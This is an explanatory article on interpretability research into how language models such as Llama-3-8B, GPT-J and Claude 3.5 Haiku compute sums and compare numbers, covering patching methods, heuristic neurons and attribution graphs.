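# How language models add and compare numbers through several partial mechanisms at once

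## What happens inside a language model when it is asked to add two numbers?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Nobody writes an addition routine into it, yet even a fairly small model will usually continue the prompt "36 + 59 =" with 95. It computes the answer in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any working. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out how. They record the numbers a trained model computes internally, change some of them and observe how the answer changes. Simple sums suit this work because each has one right answer and researchers can generate thousands of them.

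Research since 2023 suggests that different parts of a language model each provide partial information about the answer, such as its rough size or its last digit, and the model adds these contributions together. This is rather unlike the column addition taught at school. Researchers still disagree about whether a single algorithm underlies the process.

### One sum, from prompt to answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion adjustable weights, "36 + 59 =" makes four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. Each token becomes a vector, which is just a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J, an older open model that features in much of this research). That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer of the model then changes the stream, but only by adding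 to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. For each layer *l*, at each position:

h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*)

Here h is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention heads add, and m is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds.

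Only attention heads move information between positions in the model. The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, the "=" sign. That token contains neither 36 nor 59, so attention heads have to bring in information about both numbers. A head at the last position gives each token up to that point a weight, then copies a transformed version of the heavily weighted ones into that position's stream.

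An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get thousands of neuron activations (16,384 per layer in GPT-J) and passes these through a non-linear function. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly it fired. The non-linear function lets a neuron respond to a combination of inputs, for instance by firing only when both numbers being added are odd.

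After the last layer, the model compares the stream at "=" with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and if 95 has the highest probability, the model writes 95.

The logit of 95 is a sum with one term for every component that wrote to the stream, because the stream is itself a sum and the final comparison is linear apart from a rescaling step. Suppose one MLP raises the logit of every number from 90 to 99 by two, and a later MLP raises the logit of every number ending in 5 by two. Together they raise the logit of 95 by four and those of 94 and 85 by only two, even though neither MLP favors 95 over all other numbers. Real contributions are far messier, but the architecture doesn't require a model to determine its answer in any one place.

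The prompt is four tokens long only in models that store each two-digit number as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that whole numbers fit into one token up to 361 in GPT-J, 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 999 in Llama-3.1-8B. These models have to pick 95 from hundreds of candidates in a single step. Models such as Gemma-2-9B store each digit as a separate token. They must write the 9 before the 5, so they have to account for the carry from 6 + 9 before they produce the first digit. Most of the studies described here use single-token models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, warn that their results might differ for a model that splits numbers into digits, since the reliable methods people use depend on that split.

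### How to test what a component does

A component can be active during a sum without making any difference to it, so researchers intervene.

Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "36 + 59 =" and save every component's output, then run it on "21 + 17 =" with one component's output replaced by the saved version. If the probability of 95 rises and that of 38 falls, the component carries information that distinguishes the two sums. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the direction of copying determines what is tested. Copying from the sum of interest into another prompt tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. A component can be sufficient without being necessary,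 and vice versa.

Ablation switches a component off, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with an average over many prompts. Averaging over many sums keeps the information they share, such as that the task is addition and that a number comes next, and removes the information specific to 36 and 59. A small loss after ablation is weak evidence that a component plays a small role, because other components can compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these backup components and cite one study in which they made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

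Faithfulness applies ablation to everything except a chosen circuit, the subset of components that supposedly does the job, and asks how much of the performance survives. Nikankin and colleagues take the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. Call that S. Then:

faithfulness = (S with only the circuit working − S with nothing working) ÷ (S of the full model − S with nothing working)

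Their circuit for Llama-3-8B had a faithfulness score of 0.96, averaged over the four basic operations. This score is not comparable with those in *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), which defines faithfulness as the share of the full model's correct sums that the reduced model also gets right. Even under a single definition, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that scores for well-known circuits shift a good deal with seemingly minor choices in how they are tested, such as whether the researcher ablates whole components or only the connections between them.

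The logit lens applies the model's final comparison to the residual stream partway through the computation. Applied at "=" after layer 20, for example, it shows whether 95 is already the top candidate. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, Mamidanna and colleagues found the right answer reliably among the top three candidates only from about layer 24. Nikankin and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier on each layer's stream and could recover the answer from layer 16 onwards. The prompts differed, so the eight-layer gap is not exact. It may mean that the answer exists for a while in a form the final comparison cannot yet use, or that the classifiers computed part of the answer themselves.

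The lens has other limitations. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to give plausible readings for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even when the lens can read an answer, the model may not use it. Mamidanna and colleagues found only two attention heads, one in layer 26 and one in layer 28, whose output consistently read as the correct answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examined heads with the same layer and head numbers, which again ranked highest among the late heads under the lens, but removing either one left accuracy at 100 per cent.

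### Where the addition happens

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) produced the first detailed map of arithmetic inside general language models in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave GPT-J questions in words, such as "How much is 36 plus 59?", preceded by two worked examples. For each pair of questions with different operands, they replaced the activity of every attention layer and every MLP in one question with the activity from the other, one position at a time. They measured the effect by averaging the relative rise in the probability of the answer to the question the new activity came from and the relative fall in the probability of the original answer.

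Three places stood out in the patching results: the first layer's MLP at the operand tokens, attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs at the last token around layer 20. This suggested that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt and the late MLPs compute the result. Patching alone could not establish this, because changing the operands had also changed the answer.

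Stolfo and colleagues ran a control using pairs of questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the operands should still have a large effect, but patching one that carries the result should have hardly any, since the result is 32 either way. The attention layers behaved much as before. The share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) that came from the late MLPs at the last token fell from 40.2 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic, showed a similar drop. LLaMA splits numbers into digits, however, so the researchers had to restrict that test to single-digit answers.

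The late MLPs' large effect in GPT-J appears to be tied to arithmetic rather than to producing numbers in general. When the task was to retrieve a number already in the prompt ("Paul has..."), their share of the effect was only 8.7 per cent. For factual questions it was 4.2 per cent, and the main effect was in early layers at the name of the subject. There is a further hint in Pythia-2.8B, which had almost no late-MLP effect of this kind on three-number problems before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to roughly 40 per cent, and the late-MLP effect then appeared.

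Later work has largely confirmed this route and narrowed down the components involved. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, studied two LLaMA-2 models and compared sentences like "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions that replaced "plus" with a meaningless word. Fewer than 5 per cent of attention heads had much effect, and these attended mainly to the operands and the operator. Disabling the key heads and MLPs cut accuracy by around 70 per cent. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that attention also carries operand information to the last token in two Llama-3 models and in Olmo 2 7B.

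Mamidanna and colleagues tested how little information needs to pass between tokens for a model to add. In Llama-3-8B, they replaced the early layers with averages that held no information about the other tokens in the prompt, then let the last token attend to the others in only a few layers. Two layers, 15 and 16, were enough to keep 99.5 per cent of the full model's correct answers on sums of three numbers and 85.4 per cent on sums of two. On three-number sums, 5 of the 64 attention heads in those layers could transfer nearly all the information needed. The restricted model also worked on close paraphrases of plain sums, but it failed almost completely when the addition came inside a word problem or a line of Python.

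Moving the operands to the position where the model produces its answer is a separate step from adding them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that the operands reach the output position in GPT-2 XL, an older and weaker model, but suggests that this is not enough for the model to solve the sum. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small transformer built for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) and found that attention brings the operands to the "=" sign, and the MLP that follows is critical for adding them.

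Stolfo and colleagues did not explain how those late MLPs turn information about 36 and 59 into information about 95. They also treated each attention layer as a block, without separating its heads. Others soon analyzed the heads individually, but the MLPs have proved harder to explain.

### Three accounts of how the answer arises

The simplest possibility is that the model recalls the answer. It would have seen "36 + 59 = 95" during training and stored it, as it stores the capital of France. If so, the model should fail on sums absent from its training text, and damage to a single component should disable particular sums while leaving neighbours such as 36 + 58 intact. The model would have to store many sums, since just over 500,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers total 1,000 or less. GPT-J uses different routes for facts and sums, but this is only weak evidence against the comparison with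 capitals, because recalling a stored sum requires both operands, and the model first combines these at the last token.

The model may instead have learned one general algorithm that works for any pair of numbers, as Kantamneni and Tegmark argue. If so, it should do unseen sums about as accurately as familiar ones, at least within the range of numbers it represents well. Damaging a central step of the algorithm should also impair all sums about equally.

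Nikankin and colleagues argue that a language model adds by combining many partial rules. A single neuron might raise the score of every answer in a certain range, or respond whenever the first operand is even. The right answer gets the highest score because more of these rules favour it than any other answer. If so, the model should get most unseen sums right where enough rules overlap, and fail in patches where too few do. Removing the neurons behind one rule should reduce accuracy most on the sums that fit the rule, but only partly, because other rules still favour the right answer.

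Overall accuracy does little to distinguish the three, because an incomplete store of sums, a noisy algorithm and a patchy set of rules would all make mistakes. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured accuracies of 80.5 per cent for GPT-J, 77.2 per cent for Pythia-6.9B and 98.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Testing a model on unseen sums is difficult because researchers often cannot tell which sums a large model met in training. They can tell with small models, but the results depend on the range the unseen sums fall in. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small transformer that solved single-digit problems missing from its training, such as 5 + 7, without error. With operands from 0 to 19, it got none of the additions right. The first result rules out plain recall, and the second suggests that the model had not learned a general algorithm.

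Experiments that damage a model can also be hard to interpret. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed the weight directions that OLMo-2 7B relies on most when reciting memorised text. Recitation fell to between 3 and 16 per cent of its former level, logical reasoning stayed at 95 per cent or above, and arithmetic-heavy tasks fell to between 66 and 74 per cent. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and answered 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised its sums, but Merullo and colleagues note that the edit might equally have destroyed narrow, specialised machinery for exact calculation. Damage to a collection of partial rules would look the same. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment has to damage a component small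 enough to hold a single rule, then check whether the errors occur mainly in sums that fit that rule.

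## Which simple rules do single neurons follow, and do they produce the answer?

Nikankin and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on individual neurons. They studied four models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) with bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The operands ranged from 0 to 300, and they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and whose answer fits into one token. They call the collection of partial rules they describe a "bag of heuristics". Their fullest results are for Llama-3-8B.

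### From the circuit to single neurons

The team first patched one attention head or MLP at a time with activity from unrelated prompts. Most MLPs mattered, but very few attention heads did. Six heads were enough for a faithfulness of 0.97 in addition, 0.98 in subtraction and 0.96 in division. Multiplication needed 20 heads and reached 0.90.

The model uses three of these heads for all four operations. At the "=" sign, one attends to the first operand, one to the operator and one to the second operand. When the researchers blocked all earlier influence from other tokens on the operand and operator positions, the circuit worked as well as before. So the heads carry separate information about 226, the minus sign and 68, which the model has not yet combined.

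Those descriptions already contain more information than the tokens alone. In the first layer, about 1 per cent of the MLP neurons are enough for the circuit, and they respond to properties of single numbers. One fires for numbers near 17 or 170, one for numbers above 100, and one for numbers that end in 8, such as 68.

The combining happens later. The classifiers that could recover the answer from layer 16 onwards did so with high accuracy only at the "=" sign, so the team looked inside the MLPs from that layer to the end. Written out neuron by neuron, an MLP's output is:

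m(*l*) = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + …

Here z is how strongly a neuron fires, and v is its fixed output vector. Recording z over many prompts shows which sums make the neuron fire, and applying the logit lens to v shows which numbers the neuron makes more likely when it does.

When the researchers patched neurons one by one, only a few in each layer had a large effect. Faithfulness remained high when they kept the 200 strongest neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent, and replaced the rest with their averages. Each operation therefore has a set of 3,200 neurons, and the sets differ. On average, only 54 per cent of the neurons important for either of two operations were important for both.

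Two other groups have found similarly small sets. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, identified 320 neurons across the later layers of Llama-3-8B. Setting them to zero cut addition accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1. This shows that those neurons are necessary for addition, but not that they are enough. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a small set is enough by keeping only a shared set of important neurons in the later layers. For addition, keeping somewhere between 100 and 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to that of the full model, and random sets of the same size did worse. The test left attention and the early layers untouched, so it shows only that few other neurons are needed in the late MLPs.

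### Five types of rule

Nikankin and colleagues plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of operands, with one operand on each axis, to see what the neuron responds to. Many plots showed clear bands, stripes or grids. For instance, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B fires strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. The team defined five types of rule from such plots.

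| Type | When the neuron fires | An example from Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in a certain interval | An addition neuron for results from 240 to 270, which most favours 254, 255 and 253 |
| Remainder | A number leaves a certain remainder on division | A multiplication neuron for multiples of 13, which most favours 585, 936 and 546 |
| Digit pattern | A number has certain digits in certain places | An addition neuron for results with 6 in the tens place, which most favours 164, 163 and 464 |
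| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | A subtraction neuron that favours 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | A division neuron for the results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

The first three types can apply to either operand or to the result. The "several results" type applies only to division. One neuron may follow more than one rule. For example, the multiplication neuron in the table matches the multiple-of-13 rule for both operands and the result.

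A *direct* heuristic depends on both operands and raises the logits of answers that fit. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is direct, since it raises the logits of numbers in that range. An *indirect* heuristic depends on one operand, and its output vector often promotes no sensible set of answers. For example, one subtraction neuron in layer 16 fires when the second operand ends in 8, but the numbers it promotes most are 369, 271, 761 and 762, which have no obvious connection to that condition. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons supply information for later layers to use. If so, the bag of heuristics has some internal order, because some heuristics must act before others.

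Rules about the result seem to be more common than rules about a single operand, at least in larger models. Naganna and colleagues applied the same classification to neurons that matter for addition across plain sums, word problems and Python code. On plain sums in Llama-3-8B, labels about the result outnumbered labels about a single operand by about 4.5 to 1. The ratio was 3.7 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and only 1.5 to 1 in Llama-3.2-1B, which suggests that the smallest model's important neurons do less to combine the operands.

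### How a neuron gets its label

Nikankin and colleagues automated the labelling of neurons. For example, about 4,200 of the roughly 45,000 possible subtractions with operands from 0 to 300 fit the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180". To test a neuron against this rule, the procedure ranks all the subtractions by the neuron's response and takes the top 4,200. If at least 60 per cent of these fit the rule, the neuron gets the label.

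The ranking uses only the neuron's activation for an indirect rule. For a direct rule, it multiplies the activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer, so a neuron that activates when it should but gives higher logits to the wrong numbers does not count as direct.

By this method, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. How impressive that is depends partly on the 0.6 threshold, which the researchers chose as a compromise after estimating false and missed matches by hand, because nobody has an independent record of which neuron follows which rule. The threshold is also much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the range rule above would still overlap with it by about 9 per cent, because about 9 per cent of subtractions fit the rule. For "the first operand is even", chance overlap is about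 50 per cent. There are also many rules to try, and the remainder type alone allows 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number. A helpful baseline would be the share of unimportant neurons that match at least one rule under the same procedure.

Other studies have labelled different shares of neurons. Naganna and colleagues labelled 594 of their 784 shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B (76 per cent), all 733 for multiplication, but only 424 of 768 for division. Du and colleagues labelled a far smaller share, 66 of 320, but they tried only rules about a single digit of the result, such as "ends in 6". Neurons that follow range, remainder or operand rules could account for much of the gap.

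Du and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the activations of all 320 neurons together, and it identified each digit of the result with over 90 per cent accuracy. Information about the last digit must therefore be spread over many neurons, including ones that would not count as last-digit neurons on their own. This fits the idea of partial contributions quite well, but it is less tidy than one neuron per rule.

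### What happens when the rules are removed

Nikankin and colleagues used ablation in two ways to test whether the labelled neurons affect the answer.

The first test removed one rule at a time. For each rule, it used 100 correctly answered prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not. For example, 226 − 68 fits the rule "the first operand is even", and 227 − 68 does not. The test then set every neuron labelled with that rule to zero and measured accuracy again. On prompts that fit the removed rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. For most rules, accuracy fell more on these prompts than on those that did not fit.

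This fits the prediction for partial rules. The model still gets most of the affected sums right. One reason is that the neurons are imperfect. For example, a neuron labelled for even first operands may not fire on 226 − 68, so removing it has no effect on that problem. The other reason is that several rules support the same answer.

A made-up tally shows how the second reason works. Suppose that five rules each add one point to every number that fits them:

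| Rule about the result | 158 | 152 | 168 | 458 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lies between 100 and 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves remainder 8 when divided by 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

No other number scores more than three. Removing any one rule leaves 158 in the lead, but removing both the last-digit rule and the remainder rule ties it with 152. Real neurons contribute unequal amounts. Nikankin and colleagues found that prompts the model answered wrongly did not have fewer matching neurons, so they attribute most wrong answers to weak support for the right number.

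The second test removed neurons for several rules at once. For each prompt, the researchers listed the rules it fits and zeroed the neurons that matched those rules best. For 226 − 68, these would include neurons for an even first operand, for a second operand ending in 8 and for a result between 150 and 180. As a control, they zeroed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those matching rules the prompt does not fit. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they removed the matching neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

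The control is fairly easy to beat. If the labels are right, neurons for rules that 226 − 68 does not fit will be mostly inactive on that prompt, so setting them to zero will change little. The test does show that the labels, though based on simple patterns, predict which neurons matter for which arithmetic problems, but it cannot show that each label is the best description of its neuron.

Du and colleagues tried the harder task of making the model give a particular wrong answer. To change its answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they zeroed the 50 neurons most important for results ending in 6. They then set the 50 most important for results ending in 7 to their average activation on sums that do end in 7. Across all 90 possible changes of last digit, this worked 81.4 per cent of the time in Llama-3-8B. It worked 68.1 per cent of the time for the tens digit and, even with 100 neurons, only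 39.0 per cent for the hundreds digit. Changing the last digit worked less often in Llama-3.2-3B (49.4 per cent) and Llama-3-70B (42.3 per cent).

This probably could not work so often unless the neurons carried information about the last digit that the model uses. But the success rate depended on the distance between the old and new digits, which a set of independent digit rules would not predict. Changing a final 8 to a 7 worked 99.9 per cent of the time, while changing a final 9 to a 4 worked only 21.9 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues suspect that distance matters because the model represents numbers on a helix, an idea central to the rival account from Kantamneni and Tegmark.

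### Rules that people can recognise

People identified the five types by looking at plots, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge introduces human bias. About 9 per cent of the important neurons, nearly 300 for each operation, matched none of the types, and inspecting them by hand revealed no clear pattern. One such addition neuron, in layer 22, most favours 844, 839, 568 and 216. It may follow a rule that people would not think to look for, or respond to something that makes sense only in combination with other neurons. The 91 per cent figure counts neurons without weighting them by their effect, so it does not measure how much the unexplained ones contribute to the answer.

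The evidence is also stronger for Llama-3-8B than for the two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Llama-3-8B answered 97 per cent of the additions and 96 per cent of the subtractions correctly, compared with 23 and 9 per cent for GPT-J and 30 and 4 per cent for Pythia-6.9B. Because the team analysed only correct answers, its findings on the older models cover a small and perhaps unusual share of the problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark got much better addition results from both older models, but they used operands below 100 and added instructions to the prompt.

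All four models also store each of these numbers as a single token. A neuron that promotes every number from 150 to 180 would be less useful in a model that writes 158 one digit at a time.

### Neither an algorithm nor memorisation?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with neither robust algorithms nor memorisation. The evidence against plain recall is good. The important neurons respond to broad families of problems, often thousands of them, and removing a rule mostly harms accuracy on the problems that fit it. Such neurons would be unnecessary if the model stored 226 − 68 as a separate fact. But they describe the bag of heuristics as "a combination of many memorized rules", so the model still relies on some memorisation. The experiments did not compare problems that appeared in the training text with problems that did not.

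The case against an algorithm is weaker. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues call a separate, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely", partly because removing heuristic neurons does similar damage throughout training. But those neurons would be just as necessary if they were parts of an algorithm. A network that used the subtraction method taught in school would also need neurons for a final digit of 8, and removing them would cause errors in subtractions such as 226 − 68.

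*Modular Arithmetic* tentatively takes this view. A small qualitative study of neurons in Llama-3-8B, chosen because they distinguish the values of a particular digit, found many with the same kinds of pattern. These neurons could be parts of larger circuits that each handle one digit position. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise found that important neurons in GPT-J respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, close to what remainder and digit rules describe. They interpret the cycles as steps in one algorithm, but acknowledge that the model may also use other methods.

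The labels also don't explain how a neuron comes to respond to the *result*. In GPT-J and Pythia, a neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires, roughly, when the total is high enough. Suppose such a neuron received only separate descriptions of the two operands. To follow the rule "between 150 and 180", it would have to fire on 226 − 68 and 276 − 118, which both equal 158, but not when the second operands are swapped, because 226 − 118 is 108 and 276 − 68 is 208. The neuron's totals for the first two problems add up to the same amount as its totals for the swapped two, because the same four numbers contribute to both pairs. The first two totals therefore can't both be above the threshold while the swapped two are both below it, so something earlier in the model must already have combined the operands. Neurons in the Llama models multiply two weighted sums together, so they can do some of the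 combining themselves, but the labels don't show how.

Some late neurons may be strengthening an answer that earlier layers have largely worked out. Naganna and colleagues trained classifiers to read the answers to plain arithmetic prompts from the layers of Llama-3-8B. Accuracy first passed 50 per cent at layer 19 and peaked at 92 per cent at layer 29. This gradual rise could come from many rules each adding a little support, or from the model forming a rough answer early and then refining it.

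More than one explanation may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and several algorithms could match its internal activity. Llama-3-8B is much larger, so the result may not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to treat a good fit for the bag of heuristics as evidence that no algorithm would fit.

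A more direct approach is to specify the competing explanations in advance, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does for a different task, comparing quantities. It defines both the heuristics and the correct rule from the structure of the task, then measures how well each predicts the model's answers and its behaviour under intervention. Nikankin and colleagues instead inferred the rules from the neurons, and did not test a fully specified algorithm against those rules.

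## Which pathways appear when 36 + 59 is traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku?

Nikankin and colleagues catalogued rules neuron by neuron, but their labels do not show how one rule feeds into the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced such connections in two papers published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Both papers trace the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku correctly answers 95, and it also gets the other sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right.

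Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that some components estimate that the sum is near 92, while others determine that it ends in 5. The model combines the two results only in its later layers.

### A more readable copy of the model

A neuron that follows a simple rule on sums may do something quite different in ordinary text. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to the answer almost only when a sum ends in 1. An automatic description of the same neuron links it to the word "and" before lists. Such descriptions are rough, but many neurons do seem to have unrelated roles, which makes it hard to follow a computation from one neuron to another.

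Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. They call the network a cross-layer transcoder and its units features. Each feature belongs to one layer, where it takes a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream. If the total is above a threshold, the feature becomes active with that strength. It then adds a fixed vector to the imitated MLP output of its own layer, and a further vector to that of each later layer:

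a(*l*) = threshold(E(*l*) × h(*l*))

imitated m(*l*) = D(1→*l*) × a(1) + D(2→*l*) × a(2) + … + D(*l*→*l*) × a(*l*)

Here h(*l*) is the residual stream that the features of layer *l* read, E holds their reading weights, a holds their activations, and D holds the vectors they write. Training reduces the difference between the imitated and real MLP outputs and penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

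To trace a prompt, the researchers first run Haiku on it and record the attention patterns (the weight each head gave to each token) and the rescaling factors. They then build a copy of Haiku that reuses these recorded values but replaces the MLPs with the transcoder. The copy also adds back any difference between the MLPs' original output and the transcoder's, so it gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

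Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*:

strength of the connection = a(*s*) × w(*s*→*t*)

The weight w measures how strongly the vectors that feature *s* writes match what feature *t* reads, after the stream and the fixed attention heads have carried them forward. Suppose the feature for "this number ends in 9" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the feature for "add a number ending in 9". The connection has a strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The second feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of its incoming connections, so a researcher can see what made it fire.

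An attribution graph shows these connections for one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the most likely answers and the errors that the researchers added back. Pruning removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by roughly 20 per cent. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The diagrams in the two papers are simpler because the researchers grouped similar features by hand.

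### How an operand plot identifies a feature

Researchers usually label a feature by reading text that activates it. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could also test every case, because there are only 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. An operand plot is a grid with one operand on each axis, like the plots Nikankin and colleagues drew for neurons. Each square shows how active the feature is at the "=" sign for one pair of operands.

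The shape of the pattern shows what the feature depends on. Horizontal or vertical bars mean it depends on one operand, as in "add a number ending in 9". Diagonal lines mean it depends on the sum, because all pairs with the same total lie along a diagonal. A grid of separate points or smudges means the first number must meet one condition and the second another. Ameisen and colleagues call this last kind lookup-table features. The one that matters most for 36 + 59 is "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit.

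The conditions also vary in precision. Some features require an exact last digit, while others fire over a fuzzy range 2 to 50 numbers wide. Many patterns repeat every 10 or every 100, and a few every 2, 5, 25 or 50. Other features have unusual, mixed patterns, but these had less influence on the answers.

Operand plots revealed errors that the text examples had hidden. The researchers at first thought the "_6 + _9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 tended to come next in those examples. The plots distinguish the two, since a feature for sums ending in 5 should also fire on 37 + 58, but a "_6 + _9" feature should not. If an addition feature is this easy to mislabel, even though every case can be checked, labels for vaguer subjects deserve much more suspicion.

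### From the two operands to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 starts with features at the two operand tokens. For 36 there are separate features for the number itself, for its last digit and for its rough size. The same goes for 59. Attention carries this information to the "=" sign, where most of the computation takes place. The main steps are these:

| Step | Ones-digit pathway | Magnitude pathway |
|---|---|---|
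| Describe the operands | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | Near 30; near 59 |
| Represent what to add | Add a number ending in 9 | Add a number near 57 |
| Look up the pair | _6 + _9 | About 36 + about 60; about 40 + about 50 |
| Describe the sum | Ends in 5 | Near 92 |

The numbers in the right-hand column are rough labels for fuzzy ranges. A feature labelled "near 92" can be active when the sum is 95, just as one labelled "near 30" is active for 36.

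Ameisen and colleagues divide the magnitude pathway into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision one. They describe "about 36 + about 60" as medium precision, and "about 40 + about 50" appears to be a coarser version of the same step. Lindsey and colleagues treat the two as a single low-precision path. Both paths help narrow down the size of the sum, so the division matters little for the answer.

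The features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" then activate one for sums ending in 95, and together they raise the score of 95. No other number ending in 5 is as close to 92. Earlier features also affect the answer directly: "_6 + _9", for example, raises the scores of all numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers.

The simplified graph has no step for carrying the 1 from 6 + 9, although the explanation Haiku gives when asked how it got the answer includes that step. The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in contexts far from plain sums, such as tables of astronomical measurements.

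### Why the last digit needs a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues show that a single feature cannot, in general, go straight from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5". The same limitation, which they call the parallelogram constraint, prevented a neuron in GPT-J from recognising subtraction results between 150 and 180 in one step.

Suppose that a feature at the "=" sign receives information about the two numbers separately. Its total input for the sum *x* + *y* is then:

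T(*x*, *y*) = f(*x*) + g(*y*) + c

The first term depends only on the first number, the second only on the second number, and c is a constant that includes the threshold. The feature fires when T is above zero. To represent "the sum is 5", it would have to fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so T(1, 4) and T(2, 3) must both be positive. But:

T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3) + 2c

T(1, 3) + T(2, 4) = f(1) + g(3) + f(2) + g(4) + 2c

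The right-hand sides contain the same terms, so the two totals are equal. If T(1, 4) and T(2, 3) are both positive, at least one of T(1, 3) and T(2, 4) must be positive too. Whatever the weights are, the feature will therefore also fire on 1 + 3 = 4 or on 2 + 4 = 6.

A lookup-table feature doesn't run into the problem. For example, a feature might require the first number to end in 6 and the second to end in 9, so it would fire on 36 + 59 and 46 + 29. Swapping the second numbers gives 36 + 29 and 46 + 59, which meet the same conditions, so the feature should fire on them too. It could add one point for each condition met and fire only when the total exceeds 1.5.

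A later feature can then represent "the sum ends in 5" by adding up the outputs of several lookup-table features. Ten ordered pairs of last digits give a 5, including 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, and any one of them is enough. Lindsey and colleagues compare this with the addition table for one-digit numbers that many people know by heart. On this account, Haiku has memorised a table of a hundred small sums that it can reuse for much larger ones, so it need not have seen 36 + 59 before.

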